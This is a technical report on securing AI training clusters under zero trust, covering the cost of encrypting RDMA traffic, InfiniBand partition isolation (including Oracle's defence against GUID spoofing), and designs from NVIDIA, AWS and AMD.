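A compromised server also has a valid key, so the false gradients it sends carry valid tags. Zero trust shrinks the implicit trust zone from the whole cluster to the members of one job, but those members still have to trust each other's calculations. If they all share a single key, a tag does not identify which of them sent a packet.

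Google's example also leaves out the fastest links, which connect the accelerators in its AI supercomputers and include NVLink. Google treats these links as separate from the networks whose encryption it describes. The example is therefore good evidence that this method works between ordinary servers on a very large scale, but not that it works on a scale-up network.

### Whether trust has only moved

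People often complain that "zero trust" is a sales label, and they are partly right. Borchert and colleagues call it "a set of concepts and principles" and not a specification that a system can comply with, so no product can meet an official standard for it. NSA likewise says that it is not a single capability or device. A vendor's claim to offer zero trust therefore means little until the buyer knows which connections the product refuses by default and what proof it requires before allowing the others.

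A more serious objection is that the name "zero trust" is misleading, because servers that no longer have to trust the network now have to trust the identity system, the key service and the company that made the hardware. Rose and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that a compromised policy administrator could grant access that the policy forbids, and that someone who can edit the policy engine's rules could make unapproved changes. At Google, every machine relies on the keys of one signing service. An intruder who captured such a service could impersonate any machine or program, which is worse than capturing an ordinary server.

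Zero trust still requires some trust, but that trust is explicit, revocable and placed in fewer systems. Under the perimeter model, the job's security can depend on all 128 of its servers, every other server on the same network, and the switch ports and cables between them. An operator can protect a handful of identity and key servers much more carefully, for example by giving very few people access and logging every change. Relying on fewer systems helps only if the operator protects them well, because a poorly protected identity system makes an intruder's work easier.

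Explicit trust means written rules state who may vouch for whom. Google gives the example of an employee who obtains a correctly signed certificate in a network administrator's name. Other machines still reject the certificate because their policy does not allow that employee to issue certificates for that identity. An unauthenticated network has no such rule to check or audit.

Revocation is also fairly practical for servers and programs. Google sends its machines a list of revoked certificates that is only a few megabytes. To withdraw trust that comes from a server's location, an operator has to disconnect the server or reconfigure the network around it.

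The reply is less convincing when applied to the hardware maker. An operator can revoke one faulty device, but if the manufacturer's signing key leaks or a flaw affects every device of one model, replacing thousands of accelerators could take months. But operators of conventional clusters already depend on the same manufacturers, usually without any way to check what firmware their devices are running.

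## Why training traffic is hard to verify at full speed

Once a training job is running, zero trust depends on checking every packet. In an ordinary network, software on each server or a firewall between servers does this. Training traffic bypasses most of that software, and its volume is far too high for a firewall. That leaves the network card, where dedicated circuits can process packets as they pass.

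### Traffic that the operating system never handles

Much of the protection on an ordinary server depends on the operating system. A host firewall is a set of rules in the system's network code that allows or blocks packets. Monitoring programs called security agents also get most of their information about network activity from the operating system. RDMA transfers bypass the operating system, so the firewall cannot filter their packets, and the agents can at best detect that a connection exists.

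TLS fails for a different reason. The sending program encrypts data before passing it to the operating system, and the receiving program decrypts it on arrival. But in an RDMA write, the network card puts data straight into memory without involving the receiving program, so the program gets no signal to start decrypting. An experiment in *RoCE BALBOA* worked around this by having the sender set a flag on the receiving machine, whose processor checked it continually. With all 16 cores of an AMD server processor in use, throughput for very large transfers was about 3.6 gigabytes per second, or 29% of what the 100-gigabit-per-second link could carry. In training, the processor would also have to fetch the data from GPU memory, which direct transfers are meant to avoid.

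Monitoring has the same problem. In *Securing InfiniBand Networks with End-Point Encryption*, a thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, Diamond (2022) connected two workstations through BlueField-2 cards, an older generation of NVIDIA's DPU. Standard capture tools on the workstations could not see the RDMA packets. Diamond then put a third machine between them and sent the traffic through its card's operating system. Tcpdump, a common capture tool, could now see the packets but dropped most of them. A program that bypassed the card's operating system captured nearly all of them. Software can therefore monitor RDMA from a machine in the path, but the extra machine delayed traffic so much that Diamond removed it for the main speed tests.

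### More traffic than a firewall can carry

A separate firewall would not depend on the servers' operating systems, but it would have to carry all their traffic. The four scale-out paths of a Vera Rubin tray can together carry up to 6.4 Tb/s in each direction, and the 18 trays of a rack can carry up to 115 Tb/s. That is more than the 102.4 Tb/s capacity of the chip in NVIDIA's Spectrum-6 Ethernet switches, and a switch does much less work on each packet than a firewall.

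At 800 Gb/s, a 4,096-byte packet takes 41 nanoseconds to arrive, so a firewall on that link must handle 24.4 million packets a second. A 3 GHz processor core completes about 120 clock cycles in that time, and a single read from main memory can take longer. Software can keep up only by spreading packets over many cores. Faster links and smaller packets leave even less time. At 1.6 Tb/s, the firewall has half as long for each packet, and at 800 Gb/s, a 256-byte packet arrives every 2.6 nanoseconds.

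The BlueField-4 DPU in each tray can apply firewall rules and encrypt traffic at up to 800 Gb/s, which is an eighth of the tray's scale-out bandwidth. NVIDIA therefore doesn't send training traffic through it. Instead, the DPU installs the rules on the ConnectX-9 network cards that carry this traffic, and the cards enforce them.

Checking a packet's contents is harder than checking its address, although *RoCE BALBOA* shows that some inspection is possible at speed. Its programmable card ran a small neural network alongside normal packet processing to detect malicious programs hidden in RDMA traffic, without slowing a 100 Gb/s link. The model recognised 97.8% of packets that contained only such a program and 89.4% of cases where the program was part of a larger message. It was trained to distinguish programs from text, images and tables, so it would not detect a false gradient.

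### How many processor cores encryption would need

An operator could make each server encrypt and authenticate its own traffic in software instead of building one huge firewall. The number of cores this takes depends on how much traffic one core can handle, and published rates vary widely.

The best-documented figure is for IPsec, a standard way to encrypt and authenticate internet packets. *Intel AVX-512*, a guide by Zhang, Tkachuk and colleagues, describes their test on a server with two Intel processors, one encrypting each packet and the other decrypting it. Together they handled 1,895 Gb/s on 80 cores, which the guide rounds to about 25 Gb/s per core. A later Intel guide gives almost 50 Gb/s per core for what appears to be the same result, but it divides the total by 40 cores, although the test used 40 on each processor. The IPsec built into Linux is much slower. Red Hat measured 6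 Gb/s for a single stream on one core, while other cores helped with related work.

A core can go faster if it only runs the cipher and doesn't handle packets. BoringSSL's *Add VAES and VPCLMULQDQ accelerated AES-GCM* gives speeds for the cipher code in Google's encryption library. For 4,096-byte messages, these speeds range from 71 Gb/s on AMD's Zen 4 processor to 170 Gb/s on its successor, Zen 5.

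| Software | Speed per core | Cores to encrypt 6.4 Tb/s |
|---|---|---|
| Linux's built-in IPsec (Red Hat) | 6 Gb/s | 1,067 |
| Optimised IPsec (Zhang and colleagues) | 25 Gb/s | 256 |
| Cipher only, Zen 4 (BoringSSL) | 71 Gb/s | 90 |
| Cipher only, Zen 5 (BoringSSL) | 170 Gb/s | 38 |

These figures cover outgoing traffic, and incoming traffic needs about as many cores again. At the rate Zhang and colleagues measured, a tray would therefore need 512 cores, but its two processors have 176 in total. Their test somewhat understates what a core could handle in training because it used 1,420-byte packets. On the same generation of Intel processor, BoringSSL's cipher is about 1.8 times as fast with 4,096-byte messages as with 1,420-byte ones. If packet handling sped up by the same factor, a core would manage about 44 Gb/s, and the tray would still need 290 cores.

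The Zen 5 figure suggests that cores could eventually become fast enough for software encryption, but memory would still be a bottleneck. Software encryption reads and writes every byte, as does the extra copy that RDMA avoids, so it would hit the same limit.

The GPUs could in principle encrypt and authenticate the traffic themselves. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that authenticated encryption takes roughly 75 operations per byte. For the 900 GB/s that an H100, an older NVIDIA GPU, exchanges with its neighbours, this comes to about 3.4% of the chip's 1.98 quadrillion operations a second. The true share is probably far higher, because the chip reaches that speed only on its matrix-multiplication circuits, and encryption would mostly have to run on its much slower general-purpose circuits.

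### What the cost does to a training step

A slower network does not slow training by the same proportion. Suppose a training step takes 5 seconds, during which each accelerator must move 20 GB over a link that carries 100 GB/s (800 Gb/s). The transfer takes 0.20 seconds. If encryption in the network card reduces throughput by 10%, the transfer takes 0.22 seconds, which lengthens the step by less than 0.5%.

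Now suppose the data goes through software at 5 GB/s. This is about what two cores could encrypt at the rate Zhang and colleagues measured, and more than the 16 cores in *RoCE BALBOA* achieved. The transfer takes 4 seconds, which adds 3.8 seconds to the step and makes it 76% longer. A training run planned for 60 days would take about 106 days.

Much of the transfer can overlap with computation, although both calculations assume that the accelerators wait while the data moves. Accelerators work out gradients layer by layer, from the model's output back to its input. As soon as one layer's gradients are ready, the network can start adding them up while the accelerators work on the next layer. If 2 seconds of each step are available for this overlap, a transfer of 0.22 seconds fits as easily as one of 0.20, so the 10% loss adds almost no time to the step. A 4-second transfer lengthens the step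 by at least 2 seconds.

Overlap helps only if the network has spare time. If accelerators already spend 40% of each step waiting for the network, a 10% loss of network throughput makes the step 4.4% longer. On a billion-dollar cluster, that is equivalent to losing more than $40 million of equipment.

The average link speed can also be misleading. In a ring, every slice of the gradients passes through every accelerator, so one slow link holds up the whole sum. If a configuration error makes one of 512 cards fall back to software at 5 GB/s, all 512 accelerators wait the full 4 seconds.

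Brief, rare delays add up in the same way. Suppose each card has a one-in-a-thousand chance of pausing during a step, perhaps while it changes an encryption key. With 512 cards, the chance that at least one pauses is 1 − 0.999<sup>512</sup>, or about 40%. With 10,000 cards, it is almost certain. An operator who tests encrypted links should therefore measure the worst delays as well as the average throughput.

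### Why small messages suffer more

The time to deliver a message is roughly a fixed delay plus the message's size divided by the speed of the link. The fixed delay is a negligible part of the total for a 20 GB message, but nearly all of it for a message of a few kilobytes. At 100 GB/s, a 4,096-byte message takes 41 nanoseconds to transmit, and the fixed delay is typically much longer. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues, 2026) reports measured delays between two servers of 740 nanoseconds over RDMA and 8,950 nanoseconds over TCP, the internet's usual transport protocol.

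These delays add up when messages have to follow one another. To sum a small amount of data quickly, accelerators can pass partial sums up a tree and the result back down, which takes about 18 successive messages for 512 participants. Those messages take 13 microseconds at the RDMA delay and 161 at the TCP delay. *RoCE BALBOA*'s encryption circuit adds 25 nanoseconds. If each message passes through such a circuit once at each end, the 18 messages take about 0.9 microseconds longer, which adds 7% to the RDMA time. The circuits would make no noticeable difference to a large transfer.

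Such delays are also harder to hide, because the next calculation often needs the result. Mixture-of-experts models, for example, send each token to a few specialised parts of the model, which may be on different GPUs, and must collect the results before they can continue. In a model of width 16,384, at two bytes per value, one token's activations take up 33 kilobytes. Transmitting them at 100 GB/s takes 0.33 microseconds, which is less than the fixed delay that Bångsbo and colleagues measured for RDMA. Sending many tokens together spreads the delay across them, and keeping most of the exchange on the scale-up network shortens it.

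Software also encrypts small messages less efficiently. On Zen 5, BoringSSL's cipher handles 21.3 GB/s with messages of 4,096 bytes but only 1.4 GB/s with messages of 64 bytes, because each message has a fixed processing overhead.

### Tests on a network card and a switch

Diamond's thesis is useful mainly as history, because it tested encryption of RoCE traffic when hardware support was new. Earlier researchers at the same institute had failed to make BlueField-1 and two other Mellanox cards encrypt RoCE traffic in hardware. Diamond ran 45 tests with IPsec and 45 without on BlueField-2 cards joined by a 100 Gb/s cable, using different packet sizes and types of transfer. Encrypted traffic reached nearly 86 Gb/s, only slightly less than unencrypted traffic. Even if encryption caused the whole 14% shortfall from the cable's speed, it would add just 0.03 seconds to the 5-second training step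 above.

The same cards encrypted ordinary Ethernet traffic at less than 5 Gb/s, although they could carry 99 Gb/s of it unencrypted. In the encrypted setup, each packet went through the card's operating system before it reached the encryption hardware. Encrypting entirely in software on the card's own processor was faster, at just under 10 Gb/s. When Diamond replaced the cipher with a dummy that did nothing, the software still peaked at little more than 40 Gb/s, so packet handling alone limited throughput to less than half of the link's capacity. A card's advertised encryption speed is therefore a poor guide to its actual speed unless the traffic reaches the encryption hardware directly.

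Bångsbo and colleagues tried to put encryption in the switch, where it could protect many servers without special network cards. They used a Tofino, a programmable Ethernet switch that Intel has been phasing out since 2025. The Tofino has no encryption circuits, so they replaced the arithmetic of AES, the standard cipher, with lookup tables. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes and, with the key length they used, scrambles each block in ten rounds. The switch performed one round each time a packet passed through it, so a packet with 128 bytes of data, or eight blocks, needed 80 passes. A packet with 4,096 bytes would need 2,560.

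The switch's throughput peaked at 1.9 Gb/s with 128 bytes of data per packet, compared with 37.2 Gb/s for unencrypted RDMA between the same servers. With 256 bytes, the switch lost 18% of packets even at 0.03 Gb/s. A version for 384 bytes did not compile. The switch was faster than encryption on a server's processor, but the server was running a Python script that reached only 0.045 Gb/s, hundreds of times slower than Intel's optimised software.

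The switch prototype by Bångsbo and colleagues seems too slow for training, although they consider it viable for production. A single Vera Rubin tray has more than 3,000 times its bandwidth. The prototype is best read as evidence that encryption needs dedicated circuits. It also does not authenticate packets, so an attacker could still alter them, and it leaves the link between each server and the switch unprotected. It encrypts every block separately, so identical blocks still look identical after encryption, a weakness shared by the encryption in *RoCE BALBOA*.

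### What inline hardware removes and what it leaves

Inline hardware encrypts and checks packets as they pass through the network card, which removes the largest overheads. The server's processor does no extra work, the data makes no extra trip through memory, and throughput can stay close to the speed of the link. AES-GCM, the usual method of authenticated encryption, suits such hardware because many circuits can encrypt different blocks of a packet at the same time.

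*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says inline encryption is common in modern network cards, which offer up to 800 Gb/s. NVIDIA gives encryption speeds of 400 Gb/s for BlueField-3 and 800 Gb/s for BlueField-4, and claims "near-native network performance" for ConnectX-9. But *RoCE BALBOA* cites its developers' initial tests and earlier research, which indicate that BlueField's encryption hardware cannot use the card's full bandwidth. Operators should therefore measure encrypted traffic on their own cards, using their own mix of message sizes.

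Some delay is unavoidable. *RoCE BALBOA*'s 25-nanosecond figure covers only encryption, and authentication can add more. The authentication tag depends on the whole packet, so a card that writes only verified data must hold each packet until its last byte arrives. For a 4,096-byte packet at 800 Gb/s, this can take up to 41 nanoseconds. IPsec also adds about 36 bytes to every packet, which is less than 1% of a 4,096-byte packet but more than half the size of a 64-byte message.

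Encryption also takes up space on the chip. On the programmable chip in *RoCE BALBOA*, the encryption circuit used 5% of the basic logic units, while the complete RDMA design used 3.4%. A purpose-built chip would be more efficient. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) presents an encryption core, designed by an AI agent, that exceeds 400 Gb/s in a model of a 7-nanometre manufacturing process. At that speed, a 1.6 Tb/s path would need about four cores in each direction, plus circuits to compute the tags and memory for the keys.

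These circuits draw power whenever data is moving. Manufacturers generally quote the power consumption of a whole card, so it is hard to tell how much of it encryption uses. Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* says designers must keep area and power reasonable, and argues that more than a decade of use has shown that high-speed network encryption is economically viable.

Encryption from one server to another can also prevent switches from summing gradients, because a switch can't add up numbers it can't read. Without that summing, all-reduce traffic can double, so the 20 GB in the training step above might have been only 10 GB before encryption. The extra 10 GB would delay the step by 0.1 seconds, which is more than the delay from the 10% loss of throughput.

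Finally, encryption makes faults harder to find. When a collective operation stalls, engineers may want to see which connection is losing or resending packets. The connection and sequence numbers in the packet headers show this, but IPsec hides them from anyone monitoring the cable. Engineers must then rely on the cards' counters or on copies of packets that a card makes before encryption, and a faulty or compromised card may report wrong information.

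Ultra Ethernet, an industry standard for AI networks first released in 2025, can encrypt the data while leaving parts of these headers readable, according to Semiconductor Engineering. It can also authenticate network headers without hiding them. The readable parts help engineers trace faults, but they also show an eavesdropper some of the pattern of communication.

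## Limiting which machines can reach each other

An operator can stop many attacks without encryption by blocking packets between machines that have no reason to communicate. Engineers call this isolation or segmentation. It should reduce throughput very little. Every InfiniBand packet already carries a 16-bit partition key, and switches already read the packet's header to forward it, so the extra work is comparing the key with a short table. The check needs no cryptography and adds no bytes to the packet.

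Isolation can reduce the number of machines an intruder can reach. NVIDIA's largest reference design has 73,728 GPUs, which is 18,432 servers at four GPUs each. Without internal limits, an intruder on one server can send packets to all 18,431 others. If the operator runs 144 jobs of 128 servers and confines each job to its own partition, the intruder can reach only 127 others. But if one training run uses the whole cluster, all the servers have to share a partition and the intruder can reach all the others again.

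### Admitting a server through an Ethernet port

On a RoCE network, the switch port is a good place for this control because everything a server sends has to pass through it. The 802.1X standard, which Oracle uses on its RoCE clusters, works roughly as follows:

1. The port starts closed. The switch accepts login messages from the server and discards everything else.
2. The server presents its credentials, usually a certificate, and proves that it holds the matching private key. The switch relays these messages to an authentication server.
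3. The authentication server checks the credentials and tells the switch whether to admit the server. The operator's control system supplies the cluster to which the server currently belongs.
4. The switch opens the port and confines it to that cluster. A common way to do this is with a VLAN, a virtual network whose number the switch associates with every packet from that port.

After admission, Oracle relies on the network to keep clusters apart and does not trust any software on the tenant's server. A tenant with administrator rights can reconfigure the server completely, but the port stays in the same cluster.

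Basic 802.1X does not authenticate packets sent after login. An attacker with access to the cable could therefore place a small device between the server and the switch, let the server log in, and then send their own packets through the open port. Preventing this requires cryptographic protection on the link.

### One server in Oracle's InfiniBand service

InfiniBand has no login at the port, so Oracle had to build an equivalent from InfiniBand's own features when it began renting out servers with NVIDIA's GB200 chips. Its engineers worked with the hardware vendor on undocumented details and joined the InfiniBand Trade Association to get the specifications.

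Oracle's system identifies each network card by its GUID, a 64-bit hardware identifier. A server goes through these stages:

1. The manufacturing team records the GUIDs of all the cards and switches while testing a new rack. Oracle adds them to its inventory.
2. When a customer creates a cluster, Oracle's control system gives it a partition key that no other cluster on the network uses.
3. When the control system allocates a server to that cluster, it sends the GUIDs of the server's cards to the subnet manager, which associates them with the key.
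4. The subnet manager writes the key into the partition tables of those cards and of the switches next to them. The server can now exchange RDMA traffic with the rest of the cluster.
5. When the customer gives up the server, the control system removes its GUIDs from the partition. The server can no longer communicate with its former cluster.

The control system also periodically compares its records with the subnet manager's, which should reveal a server that a failed update left in the wrong partition.

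Each server is a full member of its customer's partition, so it can communicate with all the other servers there. It also belongs to the default partition, which contains every card and switch on the network and which the subnet manager uses to communicate with them. If servers were full members of the default partition too, any two tenants could exchange packets through it, and the customer partitions would not isolate them. Oracle therefore makes servers limited members. Two limited members cannot communicate with each other, so a server can reach the subnet manager through the default partition but not another tenant's server.

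A packet from one server to another can go through four checks. The firmware on the sender's card lets the server use only the partitions that the subnet manager has assigned to it. The switch next to the sender drops the packet if the packet's partition key is not on the list for that port, and the switch next to the receiver repeats this check before delivering the packet. The receiving card then compares the key with its own table. When a switch drops a packet for a wrong key, it notifies the subnet manager, which triggers an alert for Oracle to investigate.

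The checks overlap because the tenant has administrator rights over the card. A tenant who could install modified firmware on the card could remove its check, so the cards load only firmware with a valid signature. If a tenant bypassed the signature requirement, the switches would still drop packets that carried another cluster's key.

### Hardware identifiers that a tenant can change

The weak point in this design was the GUID. Oracle's engineers found that a tenant with administrator rights could change it on the card. The tenant could therefore copy the GUID of a server in another customer's cluster, and the subnet manager assigns partitions by GUID.

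If the subnet manager detected the duplicate, it would disable both cards, which Oracle treats as the best outcome. A worse outcome seems possible when the genuine server is switched off, for example during a repair. The subnet manager would then have no duplicate to detect and might put the impostor in the victim's partition.

NVIDIA's security guide warns that an untrusted card could report a false GUID, and Oracle's finding supports that warning. However, NVIDIA's marketing document *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads* describes GUIDs as hard-coded and spoofing as "nearly impossible".

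Oracle's answer is the fixed topology file that NVIDIA recommends. Each entry gives the GUIDs and port numbers of a switch and the device connected to it, the device's type, and whether the link should be active. The subnet manager compares the file with what it discovers and disables any link that does not match. A tenant who copies another server's GUID therefore loses their own connection, while the genuine server keeps working.

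If a technician replaces a faulty card and nobody updates the file, the subnet manager will refuse a healthy server. Oracle avoids this by generating the file automatically from its inventory and the planned network layout. The automation also covers hardware returned to the manufacturer for repair or replacement. An operator without an accurate inventory would have to build one first.

The subnet manager uses the topology file to check only that the expected GUID appears at the expected port. A card can report any GUID, so a substitute device connected to the right port would pass if it reported the right one. The design therefore still depends on location, although Oracle has recorded the location in advance and the tenant cannot change it. Port login with a certificate gives stronger evidence of identity because the server has to prove that it holds a secret.

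### Keeping tenants away from the subnet manager

Partitions are only as secure as the subnet manager that writes them, so Oracle uses several separate controls to stop a tenant from impersonating or overloading the manager.

The first control is the management key, a 64-bit number that a device requires before it accepts changes to its configuration. According to Oracle, most InfiniBand operators use one key for the whole network. Anyone who learned that key could reconfigure every switch. Oracle gives each card and switch its own key and replaces all the keys daily, so a leaked key exposes one device for a day at most. Daily replacement helps less against an attacker who is already tapping a device's management traffic, because they could presumably read each new key as well.

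A rogue program might also try to take over as the subnet manager by the normal procedure. InfiniBand allows standby managers, and the one with the highest priority takes control, or the one with the lower GUID if two have the same priority. Oracle runs its own manager at the highest priority and requires a separate secret before it will hand over control. NVIDIA's software can also restrict the role to a list of approved GUIDs, which protects less well if an attacker can change its GUID.

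If the subnet manager is absent, devices can stop enforcing their management keys after a waiting period, which NVIDIA recommends setting to 60 seconds. Oracle therefore also uses a feature of the cards, which NVIDIA calls the SMP firewall, to stop tenants' servers from sending any configuration packets. Oracle locks this setting with a private key before it hands the server to a customer.

Servers still need to send the subnet manager some requests, for example to look up a route, and a tenant could try to overload it with these. Oracle limits how fast the subnet manager's card accepts requests, both in total and from each server, and also limits the size of bursts. Without the limit for each server, one tenant could use up the total allowance and block everyone else's requests. Sensitive requests, such as those for other devices' GUIDs, need a further key that Oracle changes periodically.

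### Protections that operators have to turn on

Not every InfiniBand cluster is configured like Oracle's. In its guidelines, NVIDIA instructs operators to make servers limited members of the default partition, enable keys for each kind of management traffic, choose random values for them and turn on periodic replacement. It recommends replacing the keys every 24 hours, the interval Oracle uses, and its software can replace them as often as every 10 minutes. Periodic replacement works only for port-specific keys. NVIDIA lists the topology file and the SMP firewall separately, as additional defences.

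NVIDIA acknowledges that operators often leave such protections unused, and attributes this to InfiniBand being less widely understood than Ethernet. It does not estimate how many clusters lack them. The company has added three ready-made security profiles to its management software, which it says cut setup time from hours or days to minutes. One is for single-tenant clusters. The Bare Metal Cloud profile separates tenants by partition key, and the Secured Bare Metal Cloud profile adds management keys with random values, a list of permitted GUIDs and limits on management requests.

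The secured profile is probably the better choice for an operator who rents out whole servers, because the ordinary cloud profile, as NVIDIA describes it, leaves the subnet manager less protected. Even the description of the secured profile doesn't mention the topology file or the SMP firewall. A list of permitted GUIDs would not by itself stop a tenant from copying one of them. The software can also audit a network's settings and logs and give it a security score. The audit can expose a forgotten setting, but it doesn't test the network by attacking it.

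InfiniBand partitions do not separate tenants cryptographically, although NVIDIA describes them that way. NVIDIA states in its own security guide that InfiniBand keys play no part in cryptography. Ethernet switches enforce VLANs in hardware too, so NVIDIA is wrong to say that partitions are stronger because VLANs are software constructs. InfiniBand's advantage is that both the switch and the server's own network card check the partition, though an Ethernet operator can get a similar second check from a DPU.

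### Controlling the network cards from a DPU

The switch cannot control what happens inside a server, where software usually configures the network cards. On a rented server, that software belongs to the tenant. NVIDIA argues that security software on the host shares resources and trust boundaries with the workloads it protects, so an intruder who takes over the host may be able to tamper with the security software. A data processing unit (DPU) avoids this by using its own processor, separate from the host's, to control traffic.

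Cloud providers already use DPUs in this way on the front-end network, where all the traffic can pass through the DPU. Scale-out traffic is too fast for that. NVIDIA's answer is BlueField Astra, which it announced at the CES trade show in 2026. In a Vera Rubin tray, the BlueField-4 DPU has a dedicated connection to each ConnectX-9 card. NVIDIA describes a change of policy roughly as follows:

1. The provider's control system sends the policy to the DPU through a port that the tenant cannot use.
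2. Software on the DPU's own processor translates the policy into rules and writes them to the ConnectX-9 cards. The instructions do not pass through the host.
3. The ConnectX-9 cards apply the rules in hardware to the packets that the tenant's programs send and receive.
4. The DPU monitors the cards and updates the rules when the policy changes.

The tenant can use the cards to move data but cannot see or change their configuration. The DPU also starts the server and loads its operating system over the network, so the rules can be in place before any of the tenant's software runs. According to NVIDIA, one policy covers 7.2 Tb/s of network capacity per tray, although only the 0.8 Tb/s of front-end traffic goes through the DPU.

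In August 2026, NVIDIA introduced Scale-In, a broader set of front-end services, with Astra extending the same policies to the scale-out network. The company now presents these products largely as a way to contain AI agents. In an interview reported in *AI networking adds security* (Albertson, 2026), Gilad Shainer, NVIDIA's senior vice president of networking, said that operators have to keep agents in their sandboxes and that security must also cover memory and storage. For a training cluster, the control over ConnectX-9 matters most.

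Existing clusters will not benefit from Astra unless their operators replace hardware. According to NVIDIA's BlueField-4 data sheet, Astra is available only on "select" Rubin platforms with ConnectX-9 cards. NVIDIA also describes Astra in connection with its Spectrum-X Ethernet, so operators of InfiniBand clusters should not assume that it replaces the protections Oracle had to configure.

NVIDIA says that Astra prevents lateral movement. If the rules work as described, this is plausible for movement between tenants, but much less plausible for movement between the servers of one training job, because the rules have to let those servers exchange RDMA traffic.

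### How AWS and AMD divide the work

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers the same Vera Rubin racks with its own network. *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2* (Buck, 2026) announced that customers could rent them from 1 December. AWS connects the racks with version 7 of its Nitro cards, which serve much the same purpose as DPUs, and with its Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), a network device that lets programs bypass the operating system as RDMA does.

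AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* explains that Nitro cards handle all of a server's access to the outside network, even when a customer rents the whole server. The main Nitro card checks its own firmware in stages as it starts, and AWS withdraws the server from service if anything has changed. Another chip holds the server's main processors in reset until the card has verified their firmware. When a customer rents the whole server, this chip also prevents the processors from altering the firmware.

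Commands to the Nitro card arrive over a dedicated control network. The card authenticates each command, checks whether the sender may issue it, and logs it. This design is much closer to NIST's model of zero trust than InfiniBand is, because the tenant's server is not on the network that carries the commands. AWS also says it has mathematically proved that the code interpreting these commands is free of memory-safety errors, a common source of security flaws. The proof does not cover the rest of the system.

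The rules for training traffic are much looser. A customer puts servers in a security group, which is a list of permitted connections that AWS enforces outside the server. AWS's *Create and attach an Elastic Fabric Adapter to an Amazon EC2 instance* specifies that the group must allow all traffic between its members for programs to bypass the operating system. EFA traffic cannot leave the customer's virtual private network or cross from one group of data centres to another, according to AWS's *Elastic Fabric Adapter for AI/ML and HPC workloads on Amazon EC2*. The result resembles an InfiniBand partition because traffic moves freely within the cluster but is strictly confined to it.

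AMD's design separates the two networks more sharply. *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) describes the Salina DPU as securing front-end traffic and a different card, the Vulcano 800, as carrying scale-out traffic. An AMD product brief lists virtual networks for multiple tenants, at up to 400 Gb/s, among Salina's uses. *Scaling Out Future-Ready AI Infrastructure*, AMD's guide to Vulcano, focuses on speed, reliability and programmability and describes no feature for separating tenants. Operators can program the card's packet processing, so they could perhaps add tenant separation themselves. Otherwise they would have to rely on the switches, as Oracle does on its RoCE clusters.

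| Design | What sets the rules | What applies them to scale-out traffic | What the tenant could otherwise misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, RoCE | Control system outside the cluster network | Switch port | The server's network settings |
| Oracle, InfiniBand | Control system, through the subnet manager | Card firmware and switches | The card's GUID and management packets |
| NVIDIA Astra | BlueField-4 DPU | ConnectX-9 card | The card's configuration |
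| AWS | Control network outside the server | Nitro card | The server's firmware |

NVIDIA says Astra gives the DPU control of all of a server's network traffic "for the first time". This can only be a first for NVIDIA's own products, because AWS described Nitro cards with that role in 2024.

### Which claims outsiders have checked

Most of what is known about these designs comes from the companies that sell them. Oracle's account is the most useful because it describes specific failures and how its engineers fixed them, including a fault in the hardware it was buying. The engineers tested the controls in their own laboratory, but the account gives no throughput figures with and without them. The claim that isolation has almost no effect on performance therefore rests mainly on how little work each check involves. NVIDIA's descriptions of Astra also explain the design without reporting test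 results.

AWS hired the security firm NCC Group to review Nitro. *Public Report* (Redford, 2023) describes an architecture review that began in late 2022 and focused on particular security claims. Those claims mostly concern AWS's own staff, for example that no employee can log in to a server or read customers' data, and that every administrative command requires authentication. *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* (Liguori) reports that NCC Group found no gaps in the design that would undermine the claims.

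The design review is useful evidence about insiders, a threat that partitions do little to address, but much weaker evidence on whether one tenant's training traffic could reach another's. It assessed a design and did not attempt to break the finished system, and it took place more than three years before AWS offered Vera Rubin on version 7 of Nitro.

AMD's performance figures also come from AMD itself. Its claim that training jobs finish up to 13% sooner is based on a simulation of 8,000 GPUs that compared three network cards per GPU with two, so it doesn't measure the performance overhead of isolation.

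In a convincing independent test, researchers would rent two clusters on the same network, use administrator rights on one to forge partition keys, copy GUIDs and flood the controller, and record whether anything reached the other cluster. They would also measure collective operations with the controls on and off. The closest academic work is the switch-based system by Xing and colleagues, which supports the general approach, but they did not test these commercial products.

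### What isolation leaves open

Isolation limits which devices can communicate, but it does not authenticate what they send. An intruder who takes over a server gains its permission to reach the other machines in the partition.

Members of a partition therefore still trust each other. An operator could in principle restrict them further. In a ring all-reduce, for example, each accelerator sends data only to the next one, so most pairs of servers don't need to communicate during that operation. But training software switches between rings, trees and other patterns, and in a mixture-of-experts model any GPU may need to send data to almost any other. Rules tight enough to hinder an intruder could easily stall the job. They also wouldn't stop a compromised server from sending false gradients to the neighbours it is meant to work with.

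Limited membership is more useful for shared services. If a storage server is a full member of a partition and its clients are limited members, each client can reach the storage but not the other clients. This does not work for the accelerators' own traffic, because training servers have to exchange data with each other.

Partitions also do not divide the capacity of shared links. An attacker could presumably carry out the congestion attack in *LoRDMA* from within its partition, since its packets only need to share a switch with the victim's. Operators need separate bandwidth limits to prevent this.

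Isolation leaves data in clear text, so a tap on a cable can read everything that crosses it. The tap may also be able to insert packets. According to NVIDIA, switches enforce partitions at the ports where servers connect. An attacker on a cable between two switches is already past the first of these checks and can copy a valid partition key from any packet on the cable. Packets inserted with that key will then carry the key that the switch next to the victim checks for.

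The remaining risk is in the components that enforce the separation. In Oracle's InfiniBand service, separation between tenants depends on the card's firmware, the key that signs it, the switches, the subnet manager, the control system and the inventory. An administrator who can edit partition membership can put a server in a customer's partition without forging a packet. If the administrator also alters the control system's records, the system might treat the change as legitimate. Attackers who can change the firmware or reach the management ports may be able to break the separation without an administrator's help.

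Moving the rules to a DPU takes the tenant's operating system off this list but adds the DPU and its software. With Astra, NVIDIA supplies the GPUs, the scale-out cards, the DPU and much of the software that coordinates them, so an error in one product could affect many clusters at once. Kerravala (2026) makes this point in *Nvidia built the AI factory* about a critical flaw in NVIDIA's software for running containers on GPUs, which the security firm Wiz disclosed in 2025. The flaw let a program escape from its container. It did not affect the network cards, but it shows that isolation software from the dominant supplier can fail too. Using switches from a different manufacturer to check the same boundary would reduce dependence on NVIDIA, but operators would have to keep a second set of rules consistent with the first.

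## Encrypting and authenticating traffic between servers

A partition protects a training job only if nobody tampers with the switches and software that enforce it. Encryption makes the job less dependent on them, because someone who controls a switch but has no key cannot read the packets that pass through it or forge packets that the receiving card will accept.

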